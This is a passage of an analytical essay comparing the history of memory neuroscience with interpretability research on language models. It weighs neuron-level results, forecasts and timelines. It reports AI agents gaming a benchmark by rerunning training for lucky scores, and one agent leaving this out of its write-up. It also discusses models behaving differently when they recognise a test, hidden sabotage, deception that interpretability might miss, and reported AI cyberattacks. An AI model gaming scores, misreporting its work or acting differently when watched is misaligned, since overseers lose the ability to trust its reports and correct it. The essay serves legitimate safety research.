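- In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations that a language model had predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement would recover 0.08 of that. The description would then recover about 0.058. The figure applies to strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

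- The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. It is hard to see how they could have done this with descriptions that were badly wrong.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines how neurons affect the model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron with activation a adds a × w to the running total that later layers read, where w is a fixed list of numbers in the weights. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Evangelist. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

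Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is not directly comparable with Cammarata's figures, because they measured what a neuron adds at a given moment, whereas he counted its functions across all kinds of text. When they tried to make models get facts wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, so the facts were distributed, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Lashley's experiments on rats had shown that a memory can be distributed, but they could not show whether its individual parts would be interpretable, as most were in these models.

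Practical tests in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* gave more mixed results. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, which is likely another parallel to the silent engrams of amnesic mice.

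### Objections

The most detailed reply so far deals with sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by a group under the name inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose least in the Granite family, by a factor of 1.4.

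Both sides can use this result. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many weights as the smallest but needs only 20 times as many neurons, so the mechanism grows more slowly than the model. But a complete account of the largest model would still have to cover 20 times as many neurons for every token.

The group also found that Tigges's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that every token passes through. Once they counted that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, but a better way of choosing neurons needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent clarity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not yet checked whether this applies to the model Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling.

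Older evidence also indicates that explanations based on single neurons can be incomplete. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, which are directions that capture as much of the variation in activity as possible. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet lacks the architectural improvements that cleaned up InceptionV1. But he admits that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

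Three researchers gave MIT Technology Review broader reasons for doubt, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. The first remark predates the measurements by Tigges and colleagues and now looks too harsh. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. This is consistent with his team's list of obstacles, since readable neurons would not remove self-repair or simplify a long task with outside tools. Hilton wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of a field that understands less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

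Financial interests are another reason for caution. Cammarata and Tigges work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and benefits if customers believe that models are readable. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Anthropic, which hosted Shone and Dunlap, has invested in Goodfire. These ties make Arora's results more important, because they came from a separate group and appeared before the essay. An outside test of the 90% figure would be more important still, and inneratom-ai plans to publish one.

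### How both 90% and 0.01% can be right

Cammarata's and Hilton's figures differ by a factor of 9,000, but they measure different levels of success. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can name, which is mostly locating, with some decoding. Hilton judges how much of a model's inner workings anyone understands, which is much closer to requiring a complete account.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and 32 billion weights, or roughly 20,000 weights per neuron. A good label describes what a neuron responds to or contributes, but it does not explain how earlier layers compute the neuron's activation or how later layers use it. The 90% figure also excludes the attention heads.

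Small gaps in the descriptions of neurons compound when a behaviour depends on many of them. Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 neurons, and each neuron's description has a 90% chance of being good enough. If all the descriptions have to be good enough, and the chances are independent, the probability of a correct explanation is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Hilton arrived at his figure differently, and a real explanation can survive some mistakes. But the calculation shows how people could understand nearly all the parts of a model while still understanding almost none of its behaviour.

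Even if every label is perfect, the number of labels is a problem. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading their labels at one per second would take a person more than three days without a break. Someone, or more likely another AI model, has to condense the labels into a much shorter explanation and check that nothing important is missing.

Both numbers are rough. Cammarata's depends on thresholds he chose, and Hilton's is an expert's judgement about a quantity that nobody knows how to measure precisely. Which one is more relevant depends on the purpose. The 90% is encouraging for anyone who wants to find the neurons that respond to signs of a test and turn them down. Proving that a model contains no hidden sabotage requires an account much closer to complete, because the 2–4% of neurons that nobody yet understands could be enough to hide it.

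### Back to the single neuron

Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists changed what they studied over about four decades. They started with single neurons that responded to a line at a particular angle or to a face, and around 1970 some suggested that one cell might be enough to represent an object. Later work, including the population vector of 1986, shifted attention to information that many neurons carry jointly. By about 2012, researchers were also studying dynamics, or how the activity of a whole population changes over time and how other brain areas read it out.

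Interpretability research followed a similar path much faster. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers found units in image models that detected recognisable objects, and evidence that selectivity can mislead appeared in 2018. In language models, researchers moved from trying to describe neurons to looking for directions across many neurons within 2023. In 2025, they were tracing how those directions interact.

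The two histories diverged in 2026, when several groups of AI researchers went back to single neurons. Neuroscientists still record single cells but have not returned to treating them as the main unit of explanation in the same way. This may be because a neuroscientist usually learns what makes a cell fire but little about what its spikes do to the thousands of cells that receive them, whereas a neuron's effect on the running total in a language model is a list of numbers in a file. Shone and Dunlap found that this list means roughly the same thing across most layers. Their John neuron looked incoherent until they read its output. Some of the neurons with mixed selectivity in Rigotti's monkeys might also make more sense if researchers could read their outputs, but nobody has been able to check.

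AI researchers have done less work on the last stage of the sequence. An attribution graph covers the computation behind one word, but an AI agent may write thousands of words, run programs and read the results before it takes an important action. To explain its behaviour, researchers have to follow how its internal state changes over all those steps, some of which happen outside the network.

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against the alternatives. They cite work on language models in which the overall algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. If that is common, a catalogue of one model's neurons will go out of date when the developer replaces the model, but researchers could reuse what they learned about the algorithm.

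## Surveys and forecasts by researchers

Researchers' forecasts are also evidence about timelines, because researchers know unpublished facts about their fields, such as which projects failed. The best source of forecasts for neuroscience is a survey of several hundred people. Most interpretability forecasts come from individuals, several of whom run companies or teams whose future depends on how soon the field succeeds.

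### A survey of neuroscientists

In 2016 a group of prominent memory researchers wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that engrams lie in specific groups of synapses. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists to check whether this consensus exists. Between August and October 2024 they wrote to 305 engram experts, whom they found through a book on engrams and searches for papers on engrams or on the electron microscopy of memory. They also wrote to 4,125 other people whose addresses appeared in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the experts $75 and the others $20 for about 20 minutes' work. Of the people with working addresses, 33 experts (12.1%) and 279 conference attendees (7.3%) responded, and 230 of these 312 finished the survey.

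Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular details. Respondents agreed less about what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a brain at rest. Most thought the atomic details of molecules would not be needed, but most also thought researchers would need the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, which the images behind today's connectomes mostly do not show. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors compare memory with genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists have not agreed on an equivalent unit for memory.

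The researchers also asked whether someone with a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, down to its molecules, and arbitrarily advanced methods could read at least one non-trivial memory from it, such as a password or the route through a maze. Among respondents, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

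Respondents also considered a brain preserved with an existing method, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at a very low temperature. Assuming the procedure had worked, their median probability that the brain would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories was 41%. Few answers were near the median, and most clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among the engram experts and 50% among the conference attendees, but with so few experts this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

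The last questions concerned whole brain emulation, a digital copy that behaves indistinguishably from the original brain. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory build one from a preserved brain, using recordings only from other animals of the same species. With recordings from the same brain before its preservation, the figure rose to 62%. Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist. These are the medians:

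| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for humans is imprecise because the only options after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The worm's wiring diagram appeared in 1986, so the typical respondent expects a faithful copy of the worm 59 years after it.

AI researchers can ignore most of these dates because they can already copy a model and run it. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, a post by a supporter of brain preservation, adds "not unlike AIs!" after the 70.5% figure. The comparison is fair, but it shows that a consensus among neuroscientists would settle little. Nobody doubts that a language model's facts are in its weights, yet researchers still cannot read most of them there.

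### Who answered

The survey's three authors all have ties to brain preservation. According to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, Zeleznikow-Johnston is affiliated with the Brain Preservation Foundation, McKenzie works for a nonprofit that preserves brains, and Kendziorra is chief executive and part owner of a company whose work includes cryonics. McKenzie writes in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* that the public previously had to rely on individual researchers' estimates, and that the survey was an attempt to improve on them.

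These interests may have affected which questions they asked, but probably not who responded, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. A more likely problem is that people who believe science can explain memory physically are more willing to spend 20 minutes on such a survey. If the whole field were evenly split, people who agreed with the statement about connections would have had to respond 2.4 times as often as everyone else to produce the 70.5% result. That seems like a lot, so most of the field probably does agree with the statement.

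The 41% is much more sensitive to who happened to respond, because it falls between two clusters of answers. Suppose 52 people answer 10% and 48 answer 75%. The median is 10%, but if five of the first group had not responded, it would be 75%. The real answers were more spread out, so the effect would be smaller.

Respondents also predicted what their colleagues would say about the preserved brain, and these predictions closely followed their own answers (a correlation of 0.76). Many neuroscientists apparently don't realise how divided their field is on this question. An interpretability researcher's impression of what their own field expects may be no more reliable.

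### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

In April 2025, Amodei published a goal for Anthropic to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" on reliable diagnosis within 5–10 years, or by 2030–2035. He had in mind something like a medical scan, which would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Most of this is decoding, and Amodei acknowledged that a complete account was far off. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, far more than the features Anthropic had found.

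His most relevant evidence was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

Whether Anthropic meets its goal depends on words that Amodei did not define. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. Nobody can tell whether a method detects "most" problems without knowing how many there are. In December 2026, the goal looks out of reach if the deadline is the start of 2027, and doubtful if it is the end. Anthropic's checks have not prevented its own models from carrying out cyberattacks on outsiders. It is too early to judge the longer forecast.

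Nanda (2025) replied in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. He now expected that current research, in interpretability or any other area, would not produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". One obstacle is that interpretability tools make errors. Another is that researchers may miss deception, so failing to find it does not prove it is absent.

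A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around the second obstacle by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% where deception might be hiding. Nanda replied that researchers may not understand as much as they think. For example, when they rebuild a model's activations from labelled features, the exact strengths of the features can carry information that the labels leave out. He also worried that many parts that make sense individually might do something unexpected in combination.

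The two forecasts are more compatible than the essays' titles suggest. A scan that caught 90% of problems would meet Anthropic's goal, but it would miss 10%, which is 100 times the failure rate Nanda's standard allows. Amodei was also writing about "very advanced" AI, which need not be superintelligent. Nanda thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several imperfect safeguards.

No one has so far produced a method that would prove Nanda wrong, but there is also no superintelligent system to test one on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. His team's move away from complete understanding, the subject of his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, fits his forecast, but it is hardly independent confirmation because he led the team. His forecast is slightly more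 credible because pessimism does not obviously benefit someone who runs an interpretability team.

He also had little confidence in his own forecast. He called predicting the course of research "a highly questionable endeavour" and said he could not reason about what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research.

### Forecasts of fuller explanations

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question, which 912 people answered, was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. To meet this standard, the AI would have to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way people could understand. Only 20% thought this more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", a range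 of 10–40%. For 2043, the survey team set an easier standard, asking whether at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer was an even chance, only one category higher than for 2028.

A true explanation of one decision requires more than decoding but much less than a complete account of the model. As of December 2026, the sceptical majority looks likely to be right about 2028. Anthropic's own specialists were satisfied with the company's attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and ordinary users of typical systems do not have even that level of explanation.

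Ho's prediction for 2028 is far bolder. When a host of Sequoia Capital's podcast asked whether people would ever confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, he answered, "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and told the hosts to hold him to it. He thought this might require a new idea of what the basic units of a model are. He also described measuring progress by how much of a network researchers can reconstruct from the concepts they have extracted, and working to raise that share. Korznikov's tests with planted features have since made this look like a poor measure. Ho deserves credit for naming a year, but with two years left, a complete account of any leading model would require a kind of breakthrough that nobody has yet shown.

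### Betting on interpretability

People also bet on interpretability at Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money. In the busiest of these markets, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…*, 789 traders have bet on whether anyone will find a pattern in a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk known for his pessimism, will decide the result.

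In comments on Manifold, Yudkowsky explained that the discovery must teach people something new about how meaning can be represented. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower does not count, because programmers could already represent such facts in 2006. Neither does finding that a model gives places map coordinates, as video games did long before then. In May 2026 traders put the chance at 26%. The market closes at the end of the year, so it will soon be a rare example of a resolved forecast. The result will be better evidence about whether interpretability has led to new science than about safety, since a researcher could detect lies using only concepts from 2006.

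The Manifold market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* comes closer to forecasting a complete account. Its standard is general agreement among researchers that they can explain and predict the model's behaviour from its parts. The market stood at 33% in April 2026, but this figure means little because only eight people had traded and the market stays open until 2055.

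In one market that has already closed, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), traders bet on how many of the 200 open problems Nanda listed in December 2022 would be solved by 2025. The count rose from 12 when the market opened in July 2023 to a final 29, or 14% after rounding down. A problem counted as solved if the list mentioned any existing work on it, so a small start could count, while a complete solution could be missed if nobody updated the list.

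Other forecasting questions measure activity rather than understanding. The median Metaculus forecast was about 7,000 e-prints on AI safety, interpretability or explainability between 2021 and 2026. Manifold traders gave a 64% chance that at least one company would bring in $10 million or more in revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. A company could earn that much by selling probes without explaining how any model works.

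### When people would need the answers

Forecasts of AI capability suggest when developers would need to understand their models. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Their rough test for replacement was that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They argued that companies were not on track to align the first of these systems, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. On that view, developers would need reliable ways to check a model's motives by 2027.

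| Date | Forecast or goal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems (a goal) | Amodei |
| 2027 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues |
| 2028 | Researchers understand neural networks completely | Ho, on Sequoia Capital's podcast |
| 2028 | Users can know the true reasons for an AI's choices (10–40%) | Grace and colleagues |
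| 2030–2035 | Interpretability reliably diagnoses very advanced AI | Amodei |
| 2043 | Some leading AI systems can be trusted to explain their actions (40–60%) | Grace and colleagues |

If both Amodei's longer forecast and the AI Futures Project's are right, reliable diagnosis will arrive three to eight years too late. But AI that can replace researchers could also work on interpretability, so its arrival could bring reliable diagnosis sooner. Amodei may have allowed for some of this, because in 2025 he already thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. He worried that even 5–10 years might be too long to wait for reliable diagnosis.

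The 2027 date is uncertain. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an earlier milestone, AI that can replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later the group changed its forecasts sharply, mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

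### How little anyone has scored

Forecasts of AI capability can at least be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's AI 2027 scenario with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does the same for a survey of predictions about 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's monthly survey of a large panel has recently covered robotics, economics, security and AI research, but interpretability is not among the topics listed.

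The count of Nanda's 200 problems is one of the few interpretability forecasts that anyone has resolved, and it drew only eight traders. The neuroscientists' median dates for emulation start in 2045, so they can't be tested yet. There is therefore almost no track record for judging whether experts in either field usually predict too early or too late, and no good basis for adjusting Amodei's 5–10 years.

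The forecasts are more useful for showing where experts disagree. Amodei and Nanda disagree about reliability, but both expect useful, imperfect detection. Of those who give dates, only Ho, who sells interpretability, promises a complete account within a few years. The neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could read memories from brain structure even in principle, so AI researchers have another reason not to assume that a model's complete weights will be enough to understand it.

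Future forecasts could be easier to score with a test modeled on Anthropic's exercise with planted flaws. An outside team could hide, say, 50 different problems in copies of a leading model, mix in some unaltered copies, and count how many problems the company's interpretability tools find and how many false alarms they raise. The company would have to say before the test what share counts as "most". A failure would be more informative than a pass, as with planted features.

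## Turning the record into a forecast

Expert forecasts of interpretability have almost no track record, so it is worth seeing what the history of neuroscience implies on its own. One way is to take the time neuroscientists needed to reach each level of success and adjust it for how AI research differs. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the calculation is meant to show which assumptions matter most, not to predict dates.

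### How long each level took

| Level | Start | End | Years | What researchers were waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | The word "engram" (1904) | Deleting a fear by killing selected neurons (2009) | 105 | Genetic tools |
| Decoding | Place cells (1971) | Reading a rat's position from many cells at once (1993) | 22 | Better electrodes |
| Controlling | The word "engram" (1904) | Switching on a memory with light (2012) | 108 | Genetic and optical tools |
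| Reading from structure | The worm's wiring diagram (1986) | No clear case of a memory yet | 40 so far | Accurate maps, and theory |
| Complete account | The worm's wiring diagram (1986) | Not reached | 40 so far | Partly measurement, partly theory |

Locating and controlling a memory look slowest, at 108 years, only because the count starts with Semon, who named the engram but had no way to find one. The last of the tools Liu's team needed appeared in 2007, and the team switched on a memory five years later. Worm researchers started with the wiring, their most important data, and are still working 40 years later. Their 40 years are therefore more worrying than the 108 for AI researchers, who also start with the wiring.

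### A simple model

Suppose that perfect access to the brain would have removed part of each delay and left the rest. Then

AI time = neuroscience time × share of the delay not caused by poor access ÷ speed-up.

The share is 0 if perfect access would have made the problem trivial and 1 if it would have made no difference. The speed-up is the number of years of neuroscience that one year of AI research is worth, once both fields have equally good access. For a complete account, with 40 years as the starting point, the formula gives these times:

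| Share not caused by poor access | Speed-up of 30 | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 months | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 2 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.75 | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |

The worm's timeline is counted from when researchers got its wiring diagram, so a model's should be counted from when researchers get its weights. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later nobody has a complete account of it. Eight of the nine entries in the table are shorter than that, so they underestimate how long the work takes with free access alone. They could still be right for future work if the speed-up is only now arriving, because AI systems did little of the research on GPT-2.

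Controlling allows a similar check. Once the tools existed, neuroscientists took five years to switch on a memory. Meng's team edited facts in GPT-2 XL three years after its release, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times. At a speed-up of 30 times, the edits would have taken two months. This is a single case, and hardly anyone was trying to edit facts in 2019, but it again suggests that the speed-up was small before AI could help with the research.

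### How much of the delay came from poor access

Worm researchers lacked good measurements for much of the 40 years. Randi's team published its map of how signals spread between the worm's neurons only in 2023. If poor access caused all of the delay before then, other causes would account for only three of the 40 years, a share of 0.075. Carnegie Mellon neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow gave a broader example on The Transmitter's podcast *Brain Inspired* (2025). He considers learning the biggest gap in neuroscience, and thinks nobody knows the brain's learning rule because nobody can measure it yet. By contrast, AI researchers wrote the learning rule for their models themselves.

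Other evidence points to a larger share. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that recording improved greatly over a decade while a theory connecting neural activity to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive". According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), researchers had long known where the brain's speech circuits were, but they understood the parts better only after someone proposed which computational steps speech requires. Krakauer and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argued that examining and disturbing parts of the brain is not enough to explain behaviour, however good the tools. In the extreme case, Jonas and Kording had perfect access to the video game chip, and the standard methods still did not explain it.

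The formula treats poor access and missing ideas as separate delays, but they probably overlapped. Poor data makes it hard to tell good theories from bad ones, so better data would also have sped up some of the thinking. AI researchers also inherited ideas that neuroscientists had to invent, such as population codes. Both points lower the share. However, the most accessible networks remain mostly unexplained, which suggests a higher share. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 excludes the extremes, and the evidence does not justify a narrower one.

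### An unfinished task and a much larger network

The 40 years are a lower bound, because nobody has finished explaining the worm. Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 estimated that even a faithful digital copy will take until 2045. If they are right, the 40 years become 59, and the range becomes six months to about 15 years.

A faithful copy would not be an explanation either, and researchers can wrongly believe a copy is faithful. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, using an artificial network trained to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulation walked much like a real fly, but they learned nothing about worms or flies from it. Presumably the trained network could supply whatever the worm's wiring did not. Sutter's team found the same problem in AI, where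 a powerful enough map could make a random network appear to follow any algorithm.

Neuroscientists have not agreed on whether success means predicting brain activity or understanding how the brain works. In November 2026, Brunton and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault published a debate about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on such models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Work on the worm might be finished within a couple of decades if prediction is enough, but nobody can say how long it will take if people have to understand how the worm works.

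Size is a bigger problem for the formula, which in effect assumes that a large AI model is as hard to explain as a worm. The worm has 302 neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million in its MLP layers alone, or 5,300 times as many. The formula should therefore include another factor for how difficulty grows with size, and nobody knows what it is. Three assumptions give very different answers:

- If size makes no difference, the range stays at four months to ten years.
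- If difficulty doubles whenever a network becomes ten times larger, the factor is about 13, and the range is 4 to 130 years.
- If difficulty grows with the square root of the number of neurons, the factor is about 73, and the range is 24 to 730 years.

Comparing numbers of neurons exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a worm's neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one. But the number of neurons to describe grows with a model's size. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many weights as the smallest and needs 20 times as many neurons for each token, compared with 10 times under square-root growth. This unknown factor changes the forecast more than the share and the speed-up combined, so the history of the worm puts almost no upper limit on how long a complete account of a large model could take.

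The problem is much smaller at the lower levels. A researcher can decode one variable without describing every neuron, and probes work on models of all sizes.

### Copies, fast experiments and automated researchers

Randi's team needed 113 worms to test 23,433 pairs of neurons. If one test on a small AI model takes a tenth of a second, one copy of the model could run that many tests in about 40 minutes, and 100 copies could in less than half a minute. The copies are identical, so researchers can combine the results without worrying about differences like those between animals.

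Fast experiments do not speed up the rest of the work. If a neuroscientist spends 80% of a project on experiments and 20% on deciding what to test and what the results mean, cutting the experiment time to zero would make the project five times as fast. Experiments would have to take up 97% of the time to allow a speed-up of 30, so a speed-up near 30 is plausible only if AI systems also do much of the thinking. There is also a risk of counting this advantage twice, because slow experiments are one kind of poor access. Anyone who chose a low share because of poor access has already allowed for them.

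Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of that thinking in *TasteVal*. They divided eight AI research problems among 24 human experts and gave the same problems to 20 AI models. Each expert or model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent did all the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needed 20 hours on a chip and a model needed 10, the model would count as twice as efficient.

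The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the leading model would be more than 30 times as efficient as the best expert in another 11 months.

But this figure applies only to experiments, and the formula uses the speed-up for the whole project. If experiments take half of a project's time, doing them 2.3 times as efficiently speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.4. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to check. And the models' final scores, regardless of computing time, had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but their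 best results are improving more slowly, and those matter more than speed for a problem that no expert has solved.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Two AI agents had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. After adjusting for the extra time its method took, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned it only in passing. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in their training data still did not match it.

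AI also still has difficulty judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *rTaste* (2026) had agents predict the outcomes of experiments and found them worse at judging their own proposals. It also cites a risk assessment by METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set their research agendas.

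These weaknesses matter more in interpretability than in most AI research. If an agent claims to have made a training script faster, anyone can check by timing the script. In interpretability, however, near-random features scored almost as well as properly trained ones on a common test, so an agent that works to raise such a score could produce thousands of convincing but wrong explanations. Automated researchers should help most where the answer is known, as with planted features, or where a prediction can be proved wrong, as when Gao's team predicted that long lists would confuse their model. They will help least with finding concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

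A speed-up of about 3 is therefore easier to defend today than one of 30. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. They were 1.8 times as fast, but the experiment compared two AI models on a script-timing task and does not show how much either model helps a researcher compared with working unaided. The figure of 3 may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast despite their disappointing results, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

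### New models, more weights and fewer people

Worm researchers have studied the same animal for 40 years, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Suppose researchers need two years to explain one model completely, and a new model appears every six months. By the time they finish, the model is four generations old. They can keep up only if at least three-quarters of the work carries over to each new model, so that explaining the next one takes six months or less. If only half carries over, each new model takes a year to explain, and researchers fall further behind with every release.

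Nobody has measured how much of what is learned about one model carries over to the next. General methods and some algorithms seem to carry over, but labels for individual neurons mostly do not. Even a short study can be out of date by the time it appears. For example, new leading models came out after Epoch AI built its test but before it finished the write-up.

AI models also have far more connections than any circuit neuroscientists have mapped. Qwen3-32B has 32 billion weights, about 640 times the number of synapses in the fruit fly connectome and 60 times the number in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Researchers have not finished correcting the mouse map, let alone explaining it. AI researchers do not have to trace a model's connections, but they still have to work out what those connections do.

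Fewer people have worked on interpretability than on the neuroscience of memory, and for less time. Scientists have looked for engrams since 1904 and have studied how modern neural networks work since about 2014. The contact list for the 2024 survey of neuroscientists included more than 4,000 people from the programmes of a single specialised conference.

More money and staff would help, but perhaps less than they helped neuroscience. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) compared a 2014 book of essays about the coming decades of brain research with what followed. Projects to catalogue the brain's cells and connections, which had detailed plans and budgets, delivered the data they had promised. The Human Brain Project had a larger budget but did not deliver its simulation of the brain. Organisations are good at producing measurements on schedule, but AI researchers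 already have those and are short of explanations, which are much harder to schedule. Mineault also found that forecasters were very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially, so a forecast based on today's AI researchers could greatly underestimate the speed of progress.

The last difference, which has no parallel in worms, is that an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did before its release. Researchers have complete access to the model during a test, but they want to know what happens inside it when it believes the situation is real. Suppressing the signal for being tested helped in Sonnet 4.5 because researchers knew what to look for, but they may not find every such signal in a more capable model.

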